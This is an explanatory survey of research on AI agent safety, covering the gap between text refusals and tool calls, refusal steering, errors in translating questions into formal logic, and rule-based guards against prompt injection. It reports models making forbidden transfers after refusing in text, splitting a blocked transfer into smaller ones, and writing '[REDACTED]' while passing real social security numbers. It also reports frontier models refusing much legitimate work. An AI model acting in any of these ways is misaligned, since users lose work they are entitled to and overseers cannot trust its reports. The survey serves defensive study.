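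With tools, Llama attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 85% of runs where the request was ambiguous, such as one that described the transfer as an internal correction. The rate was 63% for plain requests and 12% for emergencies. Mistral's rates were 76% for ambiguous requests, 0% for plain requests and 18% for emergencies. In one example, a model that had refused in text to move $2,000 sent two transfers of $1,000 instead.

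Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic runs but completed them in only 41%, and they credit the bank's controls with stopping the rest. The gap may just reflect how they counted, because half of the 100 runs used a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers. A model that attempted violations equally often in both versions would complete half of its attempts.

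### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira gave models tools in every run and compared each final reply with the tool calls before it. They tested six leading models from early 2026 in 17,420 runs across fields such as pharmaceuticals, law and finance. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs where it refused in text.

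Because the reply came after the tool calls, some of these models may have looked at the data and then declined to share it, but that does not explain every case. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing a tool real values, such as the social security numbers in the test data. In another run, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it, then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that access controls would stop anything improper. Rules outside the model blocked that attempt, but across the experiment blocking had no detectable effect on how often models made such attempts.

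Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch in a simpler setting. They gave seven small open models a web address, a tool that could fetch the page, and 296 harmful tasks. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for these tasks. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, so the researchers also had another model judge the answers. Mistral-7B would have looked like the safest of the seven by tool calls alone, since it fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from its own knowledge.

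### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction among these numbers controlled refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues estimated this *refusal direction* from each model's average activations on harmful and benign chat prompts:

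r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The refusal activation is the projection of a prompt's activations onto r, a single number that the researchers measured just before the model began its answer. It was lower with tools than without them in four of the five models and unchanged in Llama.

Lower refusal activation predicted unsafe calls in all five, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower refusal activation than a randomly chosen run without one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

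To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls or only predicts them, Gupta and colleagues reran the tool prompts with the refusal activation set to its value in the matching chat prompt. This eliminated 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's, 34% of Command-R's and 90% of Gemma's. In most of these cases, the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

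Changing the strength of a single signal can make a model more or less likely to act, but making a call safer requires specific changes, such as leaving out protected data. Making no call is the right result for many harmful requests, but the same signal also stops legitimate work. When the signal was strong enough to remove nearly all of Mistral's unsafe calls, the model's tool use on benign requests fell from 51% to 5%. A weaker signal lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign tool use, so the method may have some value as a partial control.

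The estimated direction also captures more than refusal. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues found. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models reason in writing, their refusals depend on the chain of thought as well as the activations.

Models with tools still seem to recognise harm. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, estimated a similar direction from chat prompts in eight open models and used it to separate harmful from benign tool prompts, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model with tools would refuse it. The gap therefore seems to arise mostly between recognising harm and refusing, which gives some support to the dual pathway hypothesis.

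### How much of the gap comes from tools

Gupta and colleagues added tools but also changed the wording of their prompts, often by naming the tool to use, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Rodríguez and colleagues made the changes one at a time. A system prompt written for agents had no consistent effect on refusals. Refusals fell in all eight models when they were shown relevant tools but told to answer in prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and instructions to call a tool accounted for most of the rest. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 94% of harmful requests in chat, 55% when shown the tools and 10% when told to use them.

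Even this comparison is imperfect, because the scoring method changed when the tools became visible. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge chat replies but searched for particular tool calls in the runs with visible tools.

Fixed rules can also misclassify tool calls. Gupta and colleagues used some rules that look for words such as "bypass", which could flag a call that reports an attempted bypass and miss a harmful call in neutral language. Gemma requested a patient record using an invented patient number, 12345, so the call might have returned nothing. In most fields, Cartagena and Teixeira counted any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, even if the model made the call only to check something. However, false alarms on legitimate tasks were rare in both studies, at 1.4% to 3.4% for Gupta and colleagues and 3.8% for Cartagena and Teixeira, which is too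 low to explain rates of 52% or 79%.

### What safety instructions change

Both studies also compared a neutral system prompt with one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. The figures for the first five models are conditioned divergence on ordinary requests. Those for the other six are the share of all harmful runs that included a forbidden call, so figures can't be compared across the two groups.

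| Model | Study | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Gupta and colleagues | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gupta and colleagues | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gupta and colleagues | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | Gupta and colleagues | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command-R-7B | Gupta and colleagues | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cartagena and Teixeira | 20% | 5% | 26% |
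| GPT-5.2 | Cartagena and Teixeira | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Cartagena and Teixeira | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Cartagena and Teixeira | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | Cartagena and Teixeira | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Cartagena and Teixeira | 79% | 62% | 50% |

Safety instructions narrowed the gap for every model, nearly closing it for Gemma but barely changing it for Mistral. Part of the variation comes from how often models use tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no call in 74% of harmful runs. When it did call a tool, it was about as likely as the other five models to make a forbidden call. DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls when encouraged to use tools because, for unknown reasons, it made fewer calls overall.

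### Training on text refusals alone

Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse in text also affects its tool calls, which would not happen if the two were entirely separate. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test.

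The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests. The other four models showed no clear evidence of transfer. Llama-3.2-3B also became less willing to do benign tasks, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for them, and Qwen produced broken, repetitive output. The researchers trained each model only once, so these results show that text refusals can carry over to tool calls, but not how reliably.

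### Measurements on frontier models

The newest models do much better at avoiding harmful actions, but many also refuse or abandon legitimate work. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that look risky but are authorised with tasks that look routine but are unauthorised. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided 99.9% and completed 40.4%.

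The trade-off is more severe for some models than for others. In conversations averaging about 15 turns, *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) measured an unsafe completion rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 4% and 17%. Anthropic reports that in its coding tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

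*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong method for actions. Whether a transfer is harmful depends on what the user authorised, which the model may not be able to tell from the text, so the paper recommends enforcing permissions outside the model. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models can make better use of the evidence they see. They added a small module that used what had happened so far to revise a model's reasoning before each action. Completion of authorised tasks rose by 18 percentage points on average, and avoidance of unauthorised actions rose by 5.

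None of these studies repeats the matched comparison between chat and tools. The closest is *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which gave models tasks whose danger could be recognised only by combining facts from different screens. In one task, a model had to book a spa session for a client. One page gave the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another noted that the client was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, but in at most 22% when the user stated the danger in the request. Models also recognised the danger when asked about the same pages.

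Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five configurations of these models completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol on a low reasoning setting was the exception: it completed 84% of the harmless versions and took harmful actions in 3.6% of runs.

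## Translating a question into formal input

To call a symbolic engine, a model has to formalise the question. An engine is *sound* if every conclusion it derives follows from its input, so a sound engine can still return a false answer if the formalisation is wrong.

### A correct solver and a false conclusion

Suppose a club has the rule "Only members may enter", and everyone obeys it. Let Member(x) mean that x is a member, and let Enters(x) mean that x enters the club tonight. The rule means that anyone who enters is a member:

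∀x (Enters(x) → Member(x))

Here ∀x reads "for every x" and the arrow reads "if … then". A model might write the arrow the wrong way round:

∀x (Member(x) → Enters(x))

This formula means "every member enters". It is valid logic, so the solver accepts it without an error.

The user adds that Ana is a member and asks whether Ana enters. Ana is actually at home tonight, but the user doesn't know that. Solvers commonly test a conclusion by assuming its opposite and looking for a contradiction:

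1. The solver assumes ¬Enters(Ana), where ¬ means "not".
2. The reversed rule covers everyone, so it covers Ana: Member(Ana) → Enters(Ana).
3. Since Member(Ana) is a given fact, Enters(Ana) follows.
4. This contradicts the assumption, so the solver reports that Ana enters.

Every step is valid, but the conclusion is false. With the correct rule, the solver finds no contradiction, because Ana can be a member and stay at home. It also finds none when it tests the opposite answer, so it correctly returns "unknown".

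The reversed rule also hides conclusions that the solver should have reached:

| Fact | Question | Answer from the correct rule | Answer from the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is a member | Does Ana enter? | Unknown | Yes |
| Ben is not a member | Does Ben enter? | No | Unknown |

If the user had mentioned that Ana was at home, the reversed rule would have contradicted the facts. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver could have confirmed both that Ben enters and that he does not. Software can catch this by first using the solver to check whether all the premises can be true together. In the original version they can, so the check finds nothing wrong.

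*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions other errors of this kind, in which models drop the "for every", invent a premise, or give one predicate two names. A solver treats `like` and `likes` as unrelated predicates, so an argument fails if it needs both to mean the same thing.

### Translate-then-solve pipelines

Several systems from 2023 divided the work between a model that translates and an engine that solves. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a model broke a question into smaller ones and wrote code for them, and an interpreter, planner or logic engine ran the code to get the answer. Logic-LM translated each problem into a formal language that suited it and returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could revise the translation. In SatLM, the model wrote only the constraints that an answer must satisfy and the solver found one, whereas a PAL program has to specify the steps of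 the calculation. In Proof of Thought, from 2024, the model wrote in a restricted language in which every object had a declared type, and a program converted the result into input for an SMT solver. Declared types catch some mistakes, such as applying a predicate about people to a building.

Mathematicians call automatic translation of this kind *autoformalisation*. According to Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, the term began with proof assistants and has since spread to translation tasks outside mathematics.

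These pipelines removed many deduction errors, but error messages and types only detect input that breaks the rules of the formal language. They miss the reversed club rule because it is valid input. Error messages can even make a translation less accurate, since a model can often get rid of an error by deleting the condition that caused it.

### How often translations run but mean something else

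In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation *compiles* if Lean processes it without an error. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each translation that compiled on how well it preserved the original statement's meaning, and the researchers accepted those that both models gave at least 9 out of 10.

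In every system, more translations compiled than the judges accepted, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and revise its code after error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 of its rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, which is 23.8% of all the statements. Most of the agent's gain in compiling came from Lean's error messages, and the judges rejected nearly half of the translations that made up that gain.

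Newer models make far fewer mistakes. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements in a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. The judge rejected 54 of the two newer models' compiling translations, but a closer review found only four real errors among 454 attempts. That count leaves out any mistranslations the judge accepted. The reviewers were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work. Zhang and colleagues had first tested the reviewers on 69 rejections labelled by people, and the models did about as well as a human reviewer. Lean proofs also showed that the judge had given different grades to equivalent translations in nine cases.

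Textbook statements are short and use standard definitions, which probably makes them easier to translate. *ITPEval* (2026) uses no ordinary language and has models translate statements from other proof assistants into Lean. Of 322 translations that Lean accepted, an automatic test proved 174 equivalent to a reference version. The other 148 may also be correct, because the test often fails to find a proof that exists.

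### Ways to check a translation

A common check is to have a model translate the formula back into words, so that a person or another model can compare the result with the original sentence. If the club rule "Only members enter" was formalised in reverse, an accurate back-translation would read "Every member enters", which is visibly different. But a model that mistakes the formula for the original rule may write "Only members enter", which hides the error. Comparing the sentences also requires judgement. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) avoids that comparison by formalising the back-translation as well, so that a solver can test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This test is exact, but it can't detect a misreading that both formulas share.

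Comparing independent formalisations has a similar weakness. It exposes a mistake only if the models misread different sentences, but models tend to share errors, and people can too. *HyperLogic* (2026) warns that shared misinterpretations may remain in its set of logic problems in Chinese, even after translations by two models, several rounds of auditing and expert review.

Two formulas for the same sentence can differ without either being wrong, because the sentence may be ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Its method uses a grammar of English, written by hand by linguists, to produce the possible readings of a sentence. A fixed program converts each reading into a formula, and an SMT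 solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The system rejects a formula only after examining every reading, and abstains if it can't examine them all.

When the system did not abstain, its verdicts were almost always right on three established sets of reasoning problems and a new set designed to be difficult. The three established sets use simple, mostly artificial English, so ordinary documents would probably cause more abstentions. The system's feedback also helped models correct their translations. A repair loop fixed 4.8% of faulty translations without the feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when the model could see the closest valid reading. But the system accepts any valid reading, so it can certify the reading that all the students read the same book when the user meant that each read a different one.

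*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) is about when to trust language models in automated reasoning. Uncertainty measures estimate how unsure a model is of its translation. The simplest method is to have the model translate the question several times and measure how much the formulas differ. No such measure can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently. For example, a model that always reads "only" as "every" will produce the same wrong formula every time.

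If a trusted formal version already exists, software can compare the new translation with it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an exact definition of this kind, which allows for several acceptable versions. A formal statement F is ε-faithful to a sentence N if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε

where I is a version drawn at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept for N, T is the background theory, and T ⊢ F ↔ I means that T can prove that F and I imply each other.

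This test works badly for theorems. If T can prove both F and I, it can also prove that each implies the other, even if they are unrelated. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 counts as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that a stronger prover finds such proofs for more pairs, so progress in automated proof makes the test less useful. The two versions of the club rule don't have this problem, because neither is provable on its own and the solver can describe a situation in which only one is true.

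*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) tested two kinds of checker. BEq+, an equivalence prover, accepted 94% to 96% of pairs that were logically equivalent as wholes but unrelated in content. LeanScorer, a learned checker that uses a language model to grade similarity, accepted 42% of statements in which a small edit had changed the meaning. The paper's own checker, which compares corresponding parts of two statements and can return "inconclusive", accepted none of the unrelated pairs or edited statements. However, it still needs a trusted version of the statement to compare with, which a user asking a new question does not have.

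Faulty checkers matter even more during training. *SemantEq* notes that a model trained against a checker that accepts unfaithful statements learns to produce them.

Testing on cases with known answers requires no formal reference. In the loan calculation from earlier, the model might have compounded the interest yearly instead of monthly. A user who knows that one month's interest at 6% a year is 0.5% can work out that 10,000 should become 10,050.00 after a month. The yearly formula gives 10,048.68, so it fails the test. But a test with an interest rate of zero would miss the error, because both formulas correctly return 10,000.

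### Specifications that allow too much

Developers can also use formalisation to write the specification that a verifier checks a program against. If the specification is too loose, the program may be useless even though the proof is correct.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives the example of a program that takes a list of numbers and should return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from zero, so the correct output for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1. One candidate specification allows every correct output, but also allows −1 for this list. A second candidate is too strict. It requires a position where a number is smaller than the one before it, so it rejects the correct output of −1 for lists that have no such position.

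The usual test would catch only the second fault. If a developer checks that the specification accepts known correct pairs of inputs and outputs, the loose version passes every time. Only a deliberately wrong output, such as −1 for the list above, exposes it. Both tests are easy to run when a computer can evaluate the specification on given inputs and outputs, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) has models produce specifications of this kind.

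A specification can be too weak to rule out useless programs. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order", so a specification for sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. In the extreme case, every program meets the specification because it applies only to inputs that cannot exist, such as numbers both greater than 5 and less than 3. This flaw is harder to notice.

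A solver can detect impossible conditions by searching for an input that satisfies them. Developers can find loose requirements by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the verifier still approves it. Neither method shows that a specification is complete, because nobody can try every wrong program. The specification "The balance is higher than the amount borrowed and rises with the interest rate" excludes many faulty loan calculators, but it allows one that wrongly compounds interest yearly.

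### Theorems that do not say what was meant

The same thing happens in mathematics. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement is therefore false. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually discover the mistake.

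A misstatement that makes a theorem too weak is harder to find, because the proof still succeeds. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. He considered the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. A proof is good evidence against careless errors, since most of them would make such a precise theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that leaves something out.

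Readers sometimes mistake a correct formal statement for a different one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard's Xena post reports that for around 38 of the papers with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. This result can be misunderstood in a similar way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without such a force.

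A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate, even when the theorem stays the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this proof in Lean, the model returned a valid one that used the correct factorisation, so Lean confirmed the theorem but did not check the user's argument for it.

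Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the written version bounds a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the closest Lean version needs five. These differences affect intermediate steps, and the researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The formal proof establishes the theorem either way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a bound from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

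### Reviewing the statement instead of the computation

Critics of formal methods object that no program can check a formula against what somebody had in mind. A program can compare two formulas, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* notes that only the user knows the intended meaning. Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve in every case.

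This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a person can still check one particular statement, and can do it well if the statement is short. Defenders of formal methods therefore reply that formalisation reduces how much people have to review. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal.

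The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, is an example of this. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks made over the next day. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they proved.

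One critic claimed that the proof was an empty tautology because a predicate inside it, apparently meant to express a geometric condition, is defined as "true". *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) traced where the proof used that predicate and confirmed that the final theorem had the intended statement and relied only on Lean's standard axioms. An empty definition used only inside a proof can't make the theorem empty, since the checker still requires every step to lead to the stated conclusion. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses, where the same empty definition could have made the result worthless.

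Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, concludes that choosing the formal statement is now "the real review". Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal, and a reviewer suggested formalising it in Lean. Formalising it forced Fukui to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over without proof.

The reply is weaker when the definitions are long or new. According to Buzzard, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of translations, even though the statements came from textbooks.

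Most questions that people put to a hybrid system have no expert-reviewed formal statement in a library, so the model writes a new formalisation each time, often for a user who cannot read it. Although the club rule fits on one line, a reader who doesn't know which way the implication arrow should point would still approve the wrong version.

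## Checking a tool call against rules before it runs

Each user question usually needs its own formalisation, but people can write and review a rule about tools once and apply it to every later call. The harness receives each tool call before it runs, so developers can add a program there that compares the call with the rules and passes it on or blocks it. This check is *deterministic*, meaning that the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict. Wording that would persuade a model not to refuse has no effect on a program that, for example, compares an amount with a limit.

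### Contracts for tool calls

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a contract, using a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs:

{P} t {Q}

Here t is the tool. The *precondition* P must be true before the harness calls t, and the *postcondition* Q must be true of the result. The harness also keeps a *trusted state* S, a record of facts such as account balances. If a result r satisfies Q, the harness uses it to update S. Otherwise it discards r and leaves S unchanged. The model can read S but cannot add a fact to it just by asserting one.

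Suppose a bank's assistant has a transfer tool. The trusted state holds a balance of 5,000, a limit of 1,000 per transfer, and the customer's unused approval to pay 800 to a landlord. The contract could be:

- **P:** the amount is within the limit and the balance, and an unused approval names this payee and this amount.
- **Q:** the bank reports a completed transfer, gives a reference number, and repeats the payee and amount from the call.

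The approved payment then goes through in four steps:

1. The model requests a transfer of 800 to the landlord.
2. The harness tests P, which holds, and runs the call.
3. The bank returns a result, and the harness tests Q.
4. If Q holds, the harness lowers the recorded balance to 4,200 and marks the approval as used.

Other requests turn out differently:

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
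| 1,500 to the landlord | Blocked | The amount is over the limit and has no approval |
| 800 to another account | Blocked | The approval names the landlord |
| 800 to the landlord a second time | Blocked | The approval has been used |
| 800 to the landlord, but the bank's reply has no reference number | Call runs, result discarded | Q fails, so the recorded balance stays at 5,000 |

ToolGate's own preconditions are simpler than this one. They check only the trusted state, and the model fills in the arguments after P passes, so limiting the amount requires the extension used here.

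The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A postcondition protects the harness's records, but by the time the harness tests it, the money may already have left the account. When a postcondition fails, ToolGate tries another suitable tool. That is harmless for a weather lookup, but if a second payment tool is available, ToolGate could pay the rent twice, because the approval still counts as unused.

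Liu and colleagues measured how well ToolGate completes tasks, but not how much harm it prevents. On navigation, code repository and financial tasks, GPT-5.2's average success rate was 57.0% with both precondition and postcondition checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% with neither. The checks rejected 29.4% of all calls. Many of the rejected calls contained invented values, such as file identifiers that did not exist. Another 6.3% of calls returned empty results, often with a code that indicated success.

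### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a check whose decision procedure comes with a proof. Developers write the policy in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Each rule combines present facts, such as who owns an order, with conditions on the past. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that it was true at the last relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. For example, a bank could require that the customer has confirmed this transfer (ONCE) and that the account has stayed unlocked since the last identity check (SINCE).

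For each proposed call, LeanGuard computes one verdict:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

The final condition matters for rules that contain "not". For example, if a payee must not be on a fraud list and the list fails to load, LeanGuard blocks the transfer. A program without this condition would find no match and approve it.

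Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what a policy means and proved in Lean that the program's verdict matches it for every possible history. Lean checks this proof once, when developers build the policy, so each call only requires evaluating the policy. The proof rules out bugs in how the program evaluates rules, but not badly chosen rules.

LeanGuard takes its evidence from a snapshot of the real database and a log of earlier events, never from text in a tool result. Each customer confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. LeanGuard also records a reservation before the tool runs. If the bank never replies, the reservation stays in place and blocks a second attempt, which prevents a double payment.

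When LeanGuard blocks a call, it can return the rule that failed and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm", which leaves the model to correct the call. Lean can also search for a correction. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the model tries to spend 70 more, the search could propose 40, with a proof that the policy allows it. The search tries up to 32 edits from a list that developers consider faithful to the user's intent. The list matters because a proof that the policy allows 40 does not show that the customer wants to pay only part of a bill.

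Of 1,613 replayed denials, 252 came from faulty argument values. The search found a permitted edit for 88 of these, in a median of 2 milliseconds. No model received these edits during a task, so their effect on success is unknown.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service, and DTap adds attacks to a range of workplace tasks.

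| Measure | No check | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap attacks in the user's message that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap attacks hidden in outside content that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, models without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and models with it made none. The zero is guaranteed, because LeanGuard blocks calls using the same policy that defines which ones are forbidden. For a more independent measure, a language model judged the runs against the original written policy, though it made some mistakes. The judge flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it.

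The figure for legitimate DTap tasks is low because the researchers gave the models permission to read data but not to change it. In telecom, where few legitimate tasks require changing data, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The researchers did not test how well LeanGuard would stop attacks in the other fields under a policy that allowed ordinary bookings and payments.

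In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in what the model wrote, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. A check on tool calls can miss harmful text, while refusal training mainly shapes what a model writes and can miss harmful actions.

### Separating data from instructions

A language model reads the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material to work on. If an email contains a command, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Developers can train models to ignore such commands, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that this gives no formal guarantee and that attackers adapt to it.

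Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed in 2023 to divide the work between two models. A *privileged* model plans the tool calls but never reads outside content, and a *quarantined* model reads outside content but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on this division. If a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in the latest email, the privileged model writes a short program before anyone opens the email:

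```
email = get_latest_email()
invoice = extract(email, "payee and amount")
send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model for the `extract` step. A command in the email cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the email.

The email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong payee. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels before each call. A rule might forbid `send_money` when the payee came from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a normal message from one that leaks private data.

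CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. But a rule against paying anyone named in an email also blocks payment of honest invoices. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeL and their extension of it both blocked 17 of them.

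Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker, a program that explores every possible path, looks for violations. The rules can therefore include obligations, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". A check on individual calls cannot easily enforce this, because the violation is a call that never happens. If the model checker finds a bad path, the privileged model uses it to revise the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans that break such rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express. A check made in advance also cannot rely on knowing who will have access to a file when the plan runs.

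Labels on values can miss information that a plan reveals through which branch it takes. Suppose a plan sends Bob the word "yes" if private notes mention a merger. The word comes from the trusted plan and carries no warning label, but Bob learns something about the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that such labels protect some plans but not every plan that branches. CaMeL's strict mode, designed to close this gap, also labels whatever depends on a branch.

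Branches matter even more when a model operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model has to plan for every likely screen without seeing any of them. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Outside content could not add actions to the plan, but it could influence which prepared branches ran. Foerster and colleagues left out rules on data, partly because the meaning of a click at given coordinates depends on what is on the screen.

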